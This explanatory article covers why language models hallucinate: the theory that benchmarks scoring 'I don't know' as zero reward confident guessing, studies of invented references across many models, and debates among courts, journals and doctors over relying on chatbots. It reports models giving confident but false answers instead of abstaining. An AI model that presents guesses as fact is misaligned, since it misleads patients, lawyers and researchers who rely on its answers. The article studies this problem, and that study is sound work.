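# Relying on language models for scientific references, medical advice and legal information

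## How a language model comes to invent a source or a fact

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a large amount of text and uses them to produce new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them for scientific references, medical advice, legal information and help with coursework. Many of the answers are correct, but some contain hallucinations, false or unsupported content that the model presents as fact, and these usually read as smoothly as the rest.

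In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). Kalai is a computer scientist at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the year 2002. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Llama, from Meta, gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. All three titles are plausible for a computer scientist's work, but none of the chatbots gave the right title or year. None had searched the web.

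### Text one piece at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, usually from among the likelier ones, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

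where the bar means "given". No step in this procedure consults a list of real papers or real court rulings.

The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers adjust the model's internal numbers over enormous amounts of text until it predicts that text well. This produces a base model, which a second stage, post-training, turns into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Pretraining gives the model only examples of fluent writing. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, points out, the statements in that text are not labeled true or false.

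A language model can easily imitate a citation because the form hardly varies: surnames and initials, a year, a title in the usual wording of the field, a journal and page numbers. A title about heart disease makes a cardiology journal likely, but it doesn't indicate the third author's name or the digits of the DOI (the digital object identifier that publishers assign to each article). To get those right, the model must have retained them exactly.

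Tests show this split between the predictable and the arbitrary parts. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, asked models released between 2023 and 2026 to supply a missing reference without web search. When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, the journal and year were nearly always right, but the author list was right only about half the time. When the list was wrong, the model had typically named the correct first author and made up the co-authors.

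### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues set out to explain why such errors arise even if every sentence in the training text is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version of the argument in *Nature* in April 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

They begin by comparing the writing of statements with an easier task, sorting them. Take a pile that is half true statements and half random plausible errors, and use the language model to sort it: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The paper proves that

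error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, so the term |V|/|E| is small. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the probability the model places on the statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in real text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. That leaves the first term, which means that where a model cannot tell true statements from false ones, it will write false ones.

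Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so a model learns them and makes few mistakes, but facts such as birthdays follow no pattern. OpenAI compares the situation to labelling pet photographs. A program can learn to label them "cat" or "dog", but no amount of computing power will help it label them with the animals' birthdays.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" derives a rough lower bound for arbitrary facts such as birthdays: a base model's hallucination rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to an estimator of Alan Turing's. If a birdwatcher logs 100 sightings, and 20 are of species that appear only once in the log, the chance that the next bird belongs to an unlogged species is about 20%. Similarly,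 many birthdays that appear once are a sign that many more never appear in the training text, and a calibrated base model will give dates for those too.

The full theorem subtracts three corrections from this floor: 2/|E|; (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, which shrinks as the number N of training examples grows; and δ again. With 364 wrong dates and a billion examples, the first two terms add up to about one percentage point. The floor is zero for capital cities, which training text mentions over and over, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version, without prompts or the option of answering "I don't know", in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

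This result applies only to base models, and the paper rejects the broader claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums on a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be bad at predicting ordinary text.

The once-seen floor also fits invented references less well than one might expect. Authors and publishers publicise their work, so a paper's details tend to appear on web pages, CVs and publication servers, and in other papers' reference lists. Kalai and colleagues concede in the 2026 version that the share of references seen only once should therefore be low, yet references have been a prominent source of hallucinations. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database filled from the same text. This is plausible, and storage that loses detail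 could be expected to produce the half-right author lists in the biomedical test. But this explanation of invented references is a conjecture, unlike the once-seen floor for arbitrary facts, which is a theorem.

### Why guessing pays

Post-training could in principle teach a model to hold back when it is likely to be wrong, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers test models works against this. Most benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". Guessing someone's birthday gives a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while leaving the answer blank guarantees zero. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice under this scoring, however unsure the test-taker is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".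 The tenth, WildBench, might still score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

Two OpenAI models from 2025 illustrate the effect on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. In the 2026 paper, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined 63.2%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini.

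The remedy that the authors propose is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If the chance of being right is c, answering earns on average

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. Set t at 0.75 and the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 version prints 2, a slip.) With a 60% chance of being right, answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so it is better to abstain. At 75% the two choices break even, and at 90% answering earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 makes the penalty 1 point, a threshold of 0.9 makes it 9, and a threshold of zero is the ordinary exam.

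The mildest of these penalties, 1 point per error, would reverse the SimpleQA ranking. Per hundred questions, GPT-5-mini would score 16.0 − 20.8 = −4.8 and o4-mini 20.6 − 76.8 = −56.2. Both would score lower than a program that answered "I don't know" to everything, which would get zero.

Kalai and colleagues then tested how this affects a developer's choices. In February 2026 they put the SimpleQA questions to four leading models of the time, with and without a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answers each question twice, independently, then checks whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they do not.

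| Model | Accuracy, no safeguard | Accuracy, with safeguard | Score at 1 point per error, no safeguard | Score at 1 point per error, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would leave it out.

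How much of the problem this explains is less clear. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and a theory that blames the field's evaluations suits a company whose models are judged by them, though the paper's bad example is OpenAI's own o4-mini. OpenAI itself grants that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Their effect is indirect, because developers choose data, methods and models by their scores. The experiment shows that accuracy scores penalise a safeguard, but it does not measure how often developers have dropped a safeguard for that reason.

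Better evidence that the incentive matters comes from applying it directly in training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes models rewarded for answering "I don't know" during reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. Changing the size of the reward shifted the balance between avoiding wrong answers and preserving accuracy.

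### Closed-book answers, retrieval and abstention

Closed-book answering means the model works only from what it absorbed in training. The dissertation titles and all the references in the biomedical test were closed-book answers. Everything said above about arbitrary facts applies fully here, and the model has no information about a paper or ruling that appeared after its training ended.

In retrieval, software first fetches documents from the web or a database and gives the model their text along with the question. The model still produces its answer token by token, but it can now use the relevant passage. This helps most where closed-book recall is weakest, since the model can copy an author list that it could not have reconstructed. Even so, Topaz and colleagues recommend that retrieval systems supply the complete bibliographic record so that the model has nothing to fill in.

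Retrieval cannot guarantee that the search finds the right document, that the document is correct, or that the model describes it faithfully. Some questions also have no findable answer, such as a birthday that nobody has listed. For that reason, OpenAI expects accuracy on real questions to stay below 100% however good the search is. It adds that some models already come close to 100% on simple benchmarks.

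A model abstains when it declines to answer because it is not sure enough. Abstention replaces some wrong answers with no answer, but it adds no knowledge, and it works only as well as the model can estimate how likely it is to be right. In the biomedical test, Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the requests for a reference, far more than any other model, and about a fifth of the references it did supply were still invented. Only one of the other 25 models declined at least 3% of the requests.

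How often a model declines to answer also depends heavily on its instructions. When GPT-5-mini was told to make its best guess on SimpleQA questions, its share of non-answers fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. About nine in ten of the additional answers were wrong, so declining to answer had mostly prevented errors.

A user might instead ask a chatbot to answer only if it is at least 75% sure. The four models in the table did abstain more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard. They kept answering questions when abstaining would have scored better under the stated rule. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that few users state a threshold.

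### Kinds of error

"Hallucination" covers several faults that call for different checks, and most studies measure only one or two of them.

A fabricated reference is a citation to a paper, ruling or other source that does not exist, such as the court decisions that ChatGPT made up for the lawyers in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca*. Many fabricated references are chimeric, meaning that the model assembles them from parts of real ones, such as a real subject and a real journal with invented authors. Searching for the title in a good index will usually show that the source does not exist.

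A real source with wrong details is harder to spot than an invented one, because a search for the title succeeds. In the biomedical test, one model gave the exact title of a published study on fat tissue and the heart, but with an identifier that led to a paper on orthodontics. A reader who finds the study by its title may not check the identifier. Topaz and colleagues counted these cases, wrong author lists and outright inventions separately.

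Claim support is whether a real source says what the answer cites it for. An answer can cite a real trial correctly and still misreport its findings. Looking up the reference in an index won't catch this error; someone has to read the source. Topaz and colleagues left claim support out of their test, noting that several papers may validly support one claim and that judging whether a paper does so takes an expert.

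Many wrong answers cite no source. In November 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek were asked what the abbreviation PGGB stands for. They gave three different expansions, from a statistical method to an investment fund, and Kalai and colleagues report that all were wrong. In medicine, researchers use the term "error of commission" for an answer that recommends something wrong or harmful.

An error of omission leaves out something the person needed. A reply about a sudden severe headache might correctly list dehydration, stress and poor sleep as possible causes but fail to mention that such a headache can be an emergency. Fact-checking each sentence would not reveal the omission. Abstention does not prevent this error either, because everything the model does include can be accurate. The scoring rule above sorts answers into right, wrong and withheld, so it has no category for an answer that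 is correct but incomplete.

### How many people ask

The most detailed usage counts are for health. OpenAI reported in *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages worldwide concern healthcare, and that more than 40 million people ask about it every day. The company's weekly count rose from 230 million people in January to more than 300 million by July, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

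Estimates vary more across surveys of American adults. The health-policy organisation KFF found in March 2026 that 32% had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year (*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, 2026). Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media for health* reports that 29% do so at least monthly, also citing KFF polling. A Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025 found that one in four used AI for health information, according to HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026).

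In OpenAI's own survey, three in five adults had used AI tools for their health or healthcare within three months. That share is higher than the independent figures for a full year, so OpenAI must have asked a broader question or reached a different sample. The independent figures are safer to rely on.

Some of these people have few alternatives. Among those who use AI for health information, 19% told KFF that the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, and 18% that they had no regular provider. OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations on ChatGPT in the United States take place outside clinic hours. It also describes a Seattle patient with a rare clotting disease whose insurer had refused a treatment. He used ChatGPT to find studies and case reports, compiled them into a cited literature review for his appeal, and won in arbitration. He could have lost the case if the review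 had included an invented reference.

Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate by Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak that 89% of the biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 show signs of model-assisted writing. The estimate covers any help with the text, including simple language editing, so the share of authors who let a model supply their references is presumably much smaller.

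## Four views on when generated content may be relied on

Rules for using language models are hard to write because the tools are usually right but occasionally produce false information. Attempts so far fall into four broad groups. Courts and journal editors mostly allow the tools, provided that whoever signs the result has checked it. Companies that sell legal and clinical software prefer to make the tool itself trustworthy, by having it answer from documents and give no answer when it finds none. Some doctors and legal scholars compare the tool with the help a person would have without it, which is often none. Patient-safety organisations and critics in education want to keep certain uses off limits. Several of the people discussed below hold parts of more than one view.

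### Whoever signs must check

US courts took this position early. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case with the made-up decisions, Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote that there is nothing "inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool for assistance. The lawyers went wrong by filing decisions they had never read. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which already covered the case, anyone who signs a court paper certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law. The rule binds people who represent themselves as well as lawyers, and courts have sanctioned both.

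The American Bar Association worked out the duties in more detail in Formal Opinion 512, which its ethics committee issued in July 2024. Such opinions are advisory, since each state sets its own binding rules. The committee made no new law for AI and instead applied the existing rules of conduct one by one:

- Competence: a lawyer needs a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and cannot do, and has to keep that understanding current.
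- Confidentiality: before putting a client's information into a tool that learns from its inputs, the lawyer needs the client's informed consent. A standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough.
- Supervision: managing lawyers must set a policy on AI and train their staff in it.
- Fees: a lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for the hours worked, so the client gets the benefit of any time the tool saves.
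- Candour to the court: before filing, the lawyer must review the output, citations included, and correct misstatements of law or fact and any failure to mention controlling authority.

Outside the courtroom, the committee let the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. Its example is a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise a large set of long contracts. If the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller batch, read those contracts in full and found the summaries accurate, they may not need to read all the rest.

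Such a test gives limited assurance. If the lawyer checks 50 summaries and finds no mistakes, the tool's true error rate could still be almost 6% (the usual 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/50)). At that rate, a thousand contracts would yield nearly 60 faulty summaries. That may be acceptable in a first search for unusual clauses but not in a merger. The committee let the lawyer make that judgement for summaries, but not for citations in a court filing.

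Medical publishing has a similar rule. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, added a section on AI to them in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026). Under ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, humans are "ultimately responsible" for the accuracy of anything they produce with AI, because the output can sound authoritative and still be incorrect, incomplete or biased. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* bars chatbots from authorship because they cannot take responsibility for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality, as an author must.

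Human authors must describe how they used AI, both in the cover letter and in the paper. They must be able to vouch that the text and images contain no plagiarism, and they may not cite AI-generated material as a primary source. Concealing AI use can count as misconduct. If a journal uses AI to make a podcast or a patient summary, its editors are responsible for the accuracy of the result, according to ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*.

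Other publishers take the same position. The JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, revised its policy in August 2026. The revised policy, as quoted in NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026), holds authors responsible for all content, "whether AI generated or assisted or produced solely by humans". The preprint server arXiv enforces this principle by suspending authors for one year if they submit unchecked AI output, as CERN Courier (2026) reported.

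One advantage of these rules is that they do not depend on anyone knowing the current error rate. The bar association's 2024 opinion, for example, applies unchanged to the models of 2026. The rules also place the duty on someone who has the training to check, access to the sources, and a licence or reputation to lose. Professions already treat the work of human assistants this way, as when a law partner is responsible for a junior's research.

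The rules settle who is to blame after a failure, but they prevent failures only if people actually do the checking. They also do little to help someone at home with a rash, who signs nothing and has no training to check the answer.

### Build the checking into the tool

Makers of specialised tools would rather not depend on the user's diligence, so they use retrieval. Patrick Lewis and colleagues, mostly at Facebook's AI laboratory, named the method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in 2020. One attraction was that a developer could update the system's information by replacing its document index, without retraining the model.

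The argument is clearest in law. Published court decisions are finite in number, and the companies that sell legal research tools hold large databases of them. Software can check that each ruling cited in a draft answer exists by looking it up in the database, and remove any citation without a match. LexisNexis, one of the two big American legal publishers, advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations in 2023.

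That promise does not cover whether the source supports the claim, but the tool can show the relevant passage beside the claim, so the lawyer only has to read it.

When the search finds nothing useful, a model trained to abstain can report that instead of guessing. The user then gets either a supported answer or none. If all this works, relying on the answer is no more reckless than relying on a good textbook without checking its footnotes, as most readers do.

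The bar association's committee accepted part of this reasoning. It wrote that a tool designed for legal practice may need less independent checking, particularly where the lawyer has good reason from experience to trust it.

In Microsoft Research's *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*, a podcast series recorded two years after a 2023 book on the subject, Seth Hain described early work at Epic, which makes software for patient records. Epic's developers tried to pull the relevant parts of a patient's chart into the prompt so that the model would draft from them. Hain called the approach "somewhat brittle", though much improved. Peter Lee, the president of Microsoft Research, who co-wrote the book, recalled expecting retrieval to solve the hallucination problem outright, but it turned out to be a lot harder.

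Lee's co-author Isaac Kohane, who chairs biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, suggested that this happens because the step that selects documents usually relies on rules of thumb and lacks the depth of reasoning of the model that reads them. A capable model can therefore write a careful answer from the wrong document. Kohane wondered whether retrieval might be a stopgap. Models can now take in a million tokens or more at once, so one might read a patient's whole record without a selection step. This would remove one source of error for a single patient, but no model can take in the whole medical literature this way, so some form of search will still be needed.

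Most of the prominent advocates have something to sell. LexisNexis sells the research tool, Epic the record system and Microsoft the clinical note-taking software. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes how OpenEvidence, whose search tool answers clinicians' questions from medical literature, publicly attacked an unfavourable comparison with general-purpose models. The company objected that the benchmarks were unreliable, partly because the general models might have been trained on the questions. That is a fair objection to many benchmarks, but it also serves the company's interests. Hain and Lee are more persuasive because they admitted weaknesses in technology that their own employers sell.

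### Compare the tool with what the person would otherwise have

Kohane put the question in the title of his October 2024 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *Compared with What? Measuring AI against the Health Care We Have*. Explaining the argument on the Microsoft podcast, he said that medicine has extraordinary technology and cures but too little primary care, where most people first need help. He said he could not find primary-care doctors for his own faculty in Boston, and that even trainee doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital could not get one. He sees the same failure in Britain and France.

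Someone facing a six-month wait to see a doctor will photograph a rash and ask a chatbot what it is likely to be. In a July 2024 interview with the physician Peter Attia, Kohane said that for such a patient the tool is "better than no doctor for sure", and may be better still (quoted in Shaywitz, 2024, *Attia and Kohane Examine What It Takes To Drive AI*). He also suggested that nurse practitioners and physician assistants could work with AI where there is "literally no doctor to replace", which would keep a professional involved.

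Heedeok Han, a kidney specialist at Columbia University, thinks patients turn to the internet because their providers are inaccessible, and would do so less if providers were easier to reach, according to Columbia University's *Paging ‘Dr. ChatGPT’*. Karan Singhal, who works on health at OpenAI, believes AI can ease the scarcity of medical expertise, according to a summary in NEJM AI's *Health Care at the Breaking Point*. OpenAI gains from each person who accepts that argument. Axios' *The era of Doctor AI is already here* (2026) points out that much of the debate about whether to allow AI in clinics overlooks the people who already consult it at home.

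*We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied* (Rowe, 2026) makes a related complaint about double standards. Rowe notes that nobody warns people away from family doctors because doctors misdiagnose, although estimates of diagnostic error run at 10–15%. He argues that a rule against any system that might make mistakes would close hospitals too. Delayed care also kills people. Most of the computer systems that health services already use have no documented safety assurance, and few people object. Rowe adds that this does not justify installing more undocumented technology.

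The legal version rests on an even larger shortage. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans get no help, or not enough, with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Most tenants facing eviction have no lawyer to consult instead of a chatbot. Colleen Chien and Miriam Kim, in *Generative AI and Legal Aid* (2024), argue for giving the tools to legal aid staff, so that each can help more people. This keeps a trained person between the model and the client.

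Drew Simshaw, in *Access to A.I. Justice* (2022), warns of a two-tier system in which people who can't afford lawyers get software instead. That objection applies to the comparison argument, because "better than nothing" can be used to justify continuing to offer poor people only software. On the podcast, the journalist Carey Goldberg, third author of the 2023 book, raised a different worry about fairness. She suspected that better-off and better-connected people were the ones using AI for their health. If so, the benefit is not going mainly to the people whose needs justify it.

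Kohane himself raised a further difficulty, which he calls the expert paradox. The narrower a medical specialty, the easier it is to build an AI for it, so programs read heart scans very well. Understanding a whole person is harder, and primary-care doctors do it best. By this reasoning, the tools are weakest in primary care, where the shortage of doctors is worst. This makes "maybe better" harder to support, but it does not refute his argument, since a weak tool can still be better than no doctor.

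Whether the public gains overall also depends on how many people use a chatbot in place of a doctor they could have seen. Leave aside those who consult both. Let s be the share of users who skip an available doctor, l the average loss to each of them, and g the average gain to each user who had no doctor to begin with. The tool does more good than harm when

(1 − s) × g > s × l

or, rearranged, when s is below g/(g + l). If skipping the doctor costs a patient four times what the chatbot adds for someone without one, the balance turns negative once more than one user in five skips a visit. Advocates of the comparison rarely estimate s, and their case depends on it.

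### Keep some uses closed

ECRI, an American nonprofit that tests medical devices and investigates safety incidents, put the misuse of AI chatbots first on its annual list of health technology hazards for 2026, ahead of sudden losses of access to electronic systems and falsified medical products (*Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*). ECRI's reasons are that clinicians and patients increasingly use chatbots, that regulators do not treat them as medical devices, and that nobody has validated them for healthcare.

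One of its examples concerns surgery with an electrical cutting instrument. The current leaves the patient's body through a pad called a return electrode, and a badly placed pad can burn the skin. ECRI asked a chatbot whether the pad could go over the shoulder blade, and the chatbot wrongly answered yes. Other answers invented body parts or recommended unnecessary tests.

One model in the biomedical reference test declined more than half the requests, so ECRI's further claim that chatbots always supply an answer, reliable or not, is no longer true of every model. The warning also covers less than its headline suggests. According to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*, ECRI deliberately tested only general chatbots and left out health products such as ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence.

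ECRI does not ask for a ban either. It grants that chatbots can give valuable assistance, and advises users to verify what they are told with a knowledgeable source. It says hospitals should set up AI committees, train clinicians and audit the tools regularly. In practice this is close to the position of the courts and journal editors. ECRI disagrees with Kohane about the shortage of care. Both see clinics closing, costs rising and more people turning to chatbots. Kohane thinks those people gain something, while ECRI sees a growing danger because they have no professional to catch a mistake.

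Other doctors would divide the uses by how much harm a mistake could do. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* accepts chatbots for explaining medical jargon, suggesting possible causes of symptoms, summarising research or test results, and preparing questions for an appointment. It expresses doubt that they can yet decide how urgently someone needs care.

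The clearest call for testing on real patients comes from a dispute over how far AI should go. Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and bioethicist, and Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, predicted in JAMA that AI alone would soon give better care than doctors, or than doctors working with AI. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, responded with the history of quality improvement in hospitals. Researchers in that field distinguish structures (such as staff and equipment), processes (what clinicians do) and outcomes (how patients fare). They usually look for processes that are associated with good outcomes, then measure and promote them. Ranji sees decades of experience with this approach as a reason for caution. An AI that reasons well about a written case has performed a process well, but researchers still need to measure how patients fare with it.

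JAMA's August 2026 policy bars authors from using AI to generate or format their references, according to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026). The policy also forbids using AI to draft opinion pieces, letters and online comments, after editors saw a surge of them from people with no expertise in the topic. Authors may still search the literature with AI if they disclose it and verify what they find. RheumNow's writer used AI to research and organise the summary, and accepts responsibility for its accuracy.

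This ban barely inconveniences authors, because ordinary reference managers already produce references from stored records. Kohane's question, "compared with what?", also supports the ban here. Banning a use is much harder to justify when people have no good substitute.

Some critics think the problem is more basic than the error rate. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, published *ChatGPT is bullshit* in 2024. They take the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that is indifferent to the truth. Lying is different because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it.

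Hicks and co-authors distinguish "hard" bullshit, which is intended to mislead the audience about what the speaker is trying to do, from "soft" bullshit, which is not. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit because ChatGPT is designed to produce convincing text. They consider the word "hallucination" misleading because it suggests that a system which normally perceives the world has misperceived it, when the same process produces both true and false sentences. In their view, connecting the model to a database does not change what it is designed to do, and only makes its text more convincing.

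Their paper is about how to describe the technology, and it does not list uses to forbid. Its warning against reading confidence into fluent prose is sound, but it proves less about reliance, because a thermometer has no concern for truth either, and people rightly trust a good one. Reliance should depend on how often the output is right and whether anyone can tell when it is wrong. Training that rewards correct answers and abstention also ties the output to the truth more closely than they allowed in 2024.

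Critics in education object to dependence itself. In *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia* (2025), Olivia Guest and colleagues compare the spread of chatbots through universities with society's earlier adoption of tobacco and combustion engines. They want universities to be free to reject the tools, and they list critical thinking and expertise among the things at risk. In coursework, a teacher sets an essay so that the student will do the reading and work out an argument. If a chatbot writes it, the student has not done that work, even if every sentence is true and every reference real. Better models would not resolve this objection, and might strengthen it by making the shortcut more tempting.

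### What all four accept

All four groups accept that models still produce false statements, with or without retrieval, and that a confident tone doesn't indicate which statements are true. They also agree that a person or an institution has to be responsible for the result. Even Emanuel and Khosla, whose argument is about who gives the best care, do not propose that a program should bear the liability.

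Nearly everyone also treats some uses as harmless. The journal editors' committee considers spelling and grammar checks generally acceptable and notes how much the tools can help people who write in a second language. Guest and colleagues are the main exception, because they object to how universities have adopted the tools as a whole.

### The questions that divide them

The four groups disagree on five questions. Evidence can settle the first three, at least for a given model and use. The answers to the other two also depend on what people value.

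1. Have better models and retrieval ended fabrication? If they have, the makers of specialised tools are right about invented sources, and checkers could turn to the slower work of reading whether each source supports its claim. Lee's account on the podcast was mixed. Hallucination in base models had fallen dramatically, he said, but the newer reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were at that time hallucinating more than the simpler ones. The answer may also differ between a closed-book chatbot and a tool that checks a database, even when both run on the same model.

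2. Do people catch the errors that remain? Courts and journals assume that they can. Kohane suspects that doctors check AI-written notes meticulously while researchers are watching and much less afterwards. Emanuel and Khosla go further, in a passage that appears in Khosla Ventures' *Societal Innovation*: where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, a human in the loop tends to make the result worse. Khosla invests in AI, but the arithmetic can work out that way. Suppose a model is wrong in 2% of cases, and a reviewer catches half of those errors but also replaces 3% of the correct answers with wrong ones. The error rate after review is 1% + 2.94%, or nearly 4%. This could happen with diagnoses, where a reviewer relies on judgement. It is unlikely with references, because looking up a real paper seldom convinces anyone that it does not exist.

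3. Does what the model knows reach the person who asks? Exam questions contain all the relevant facts, but a frightened patient may leave out the one that matters or misread the reply. A large trial led from Oxford tested this with members of the public. Flashman, in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, takes the trial as a reason to teach people how to use chatbots, though he concedes that Britain's National Health Service has no obvious mandate to do so. If the conversation is the weak link, a more knowledgeable model will help less than its exam scores suggest.

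4. What is the right comparison? A chatbot can look dangerous beside a good doctor, reasonable beside a web search and very useful beside nothing at all. Flashman reports that patients who once used Google now ask chatbots, which makes the web search a realistic baseline for many of them. For a lawyer with a research database, or an author with a reference manager, the baseline is much higher. There is also a question of fairness in judging a tool for poor people against the little that they have now.

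5. Can correct output still do harm? Teachers worry about students who hand in good work and learn little from it. Emanuel and Khosla expect doctors to lose skills as they lean on AI, though they count this as a reason to trust the AI more. An accurate paragraph can be plagiarised, and an accurate answer about a blood test may have required the patient to give a private company the results. Kohane worries most about whose interests the tools will serve. Many American hospitals lose money, and scans bring money in. If an AI correctly advises that a patient does not need an MRI scan, he expects the hospital to have a reason to change the AI.

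## How often models invent scientific references

Researchers have counted invented references since ChatGPT's first months, so there is more data on whether better models and retrieval have ended fabrication than on any of the other four questions. How often a model invents references depends mostly on whether it searches. The best models of early 2026 still invented between one in seven and one in five references when working from memory. Models that search invent far fewer. In one careful test from the summer of 2026, four searching tools listed no invented papers, but without a university library login each missed more than half of the papers it should have found.

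### Early counts

For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews like those American universities assign to first-year students. The 42 topics ranged from e-cigarettes to the purpose of Stonehenge. In April 2023, they ran each topic on GPT-3.5, which was free, and GPT-4, which required a subscription. They then looked up all 636 references in the reviews.

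GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. The rate was highest for book chapters, at 70% for both models. Nearly all the invented articles carried the name of a real journal. Among the references to real works, 43% from GPT-3.5 and 24% from GPT-4 contained a substantive error, most often a wrong year, volume or page number.

Two years later, a newer model did no better on a different task. In June 2025, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues had GPT-4o write six reviews on three mental disorders (*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, 2025). It invented 35 of 176 references (19.9%), and 64 of the 141 real ones contained errors. The invented share was 6% for major depression, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, the least studied of the three. This fits the idea that a model best retains what its training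 text repeats most. But six reviews are a small sample, and errors within a review may not be independent, so the gap between disorders is less certain than the paper's significance tests imply.

A working link does not show that a reference is real. GPT-4o attached DOIs to 33 of the references it invented, and 21 of those DOIs opened unrelated articles.

### Twenty-six models working from memory

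In the closed-book biomedical test mentioned earlier, Topaz and colleagues put 26 models from eight developers through the same procedure, so their results can show a trend, unlike studies that differ in topics and prompts. The models were released between March 2023 and May 2026. The team took 69 passages from published biomedical papers in ten fields, removed one reference from each passage, and asked the models to supply it in full: title, authors, journal, year, and either a DOI or an identifier from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. They ran the tests in April and July 2026 and collected 24,518 usable responses.

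A program searched for every title in four indexes, and the team reviewed each candidate match by hand. No language model took part in the sorting. Each response fell into one of four classes:

- Verifiable (30.9%): the title belongs to a real paper, and at least one identifier leads to that paper.
- Partial match (12.0%): the title belongs to a real paper, but no identifier leads to it.
- Fabricated (55.4%): the title matches nothing in the four indexes.
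- Declined (1.7%): the model would not supply a reference.

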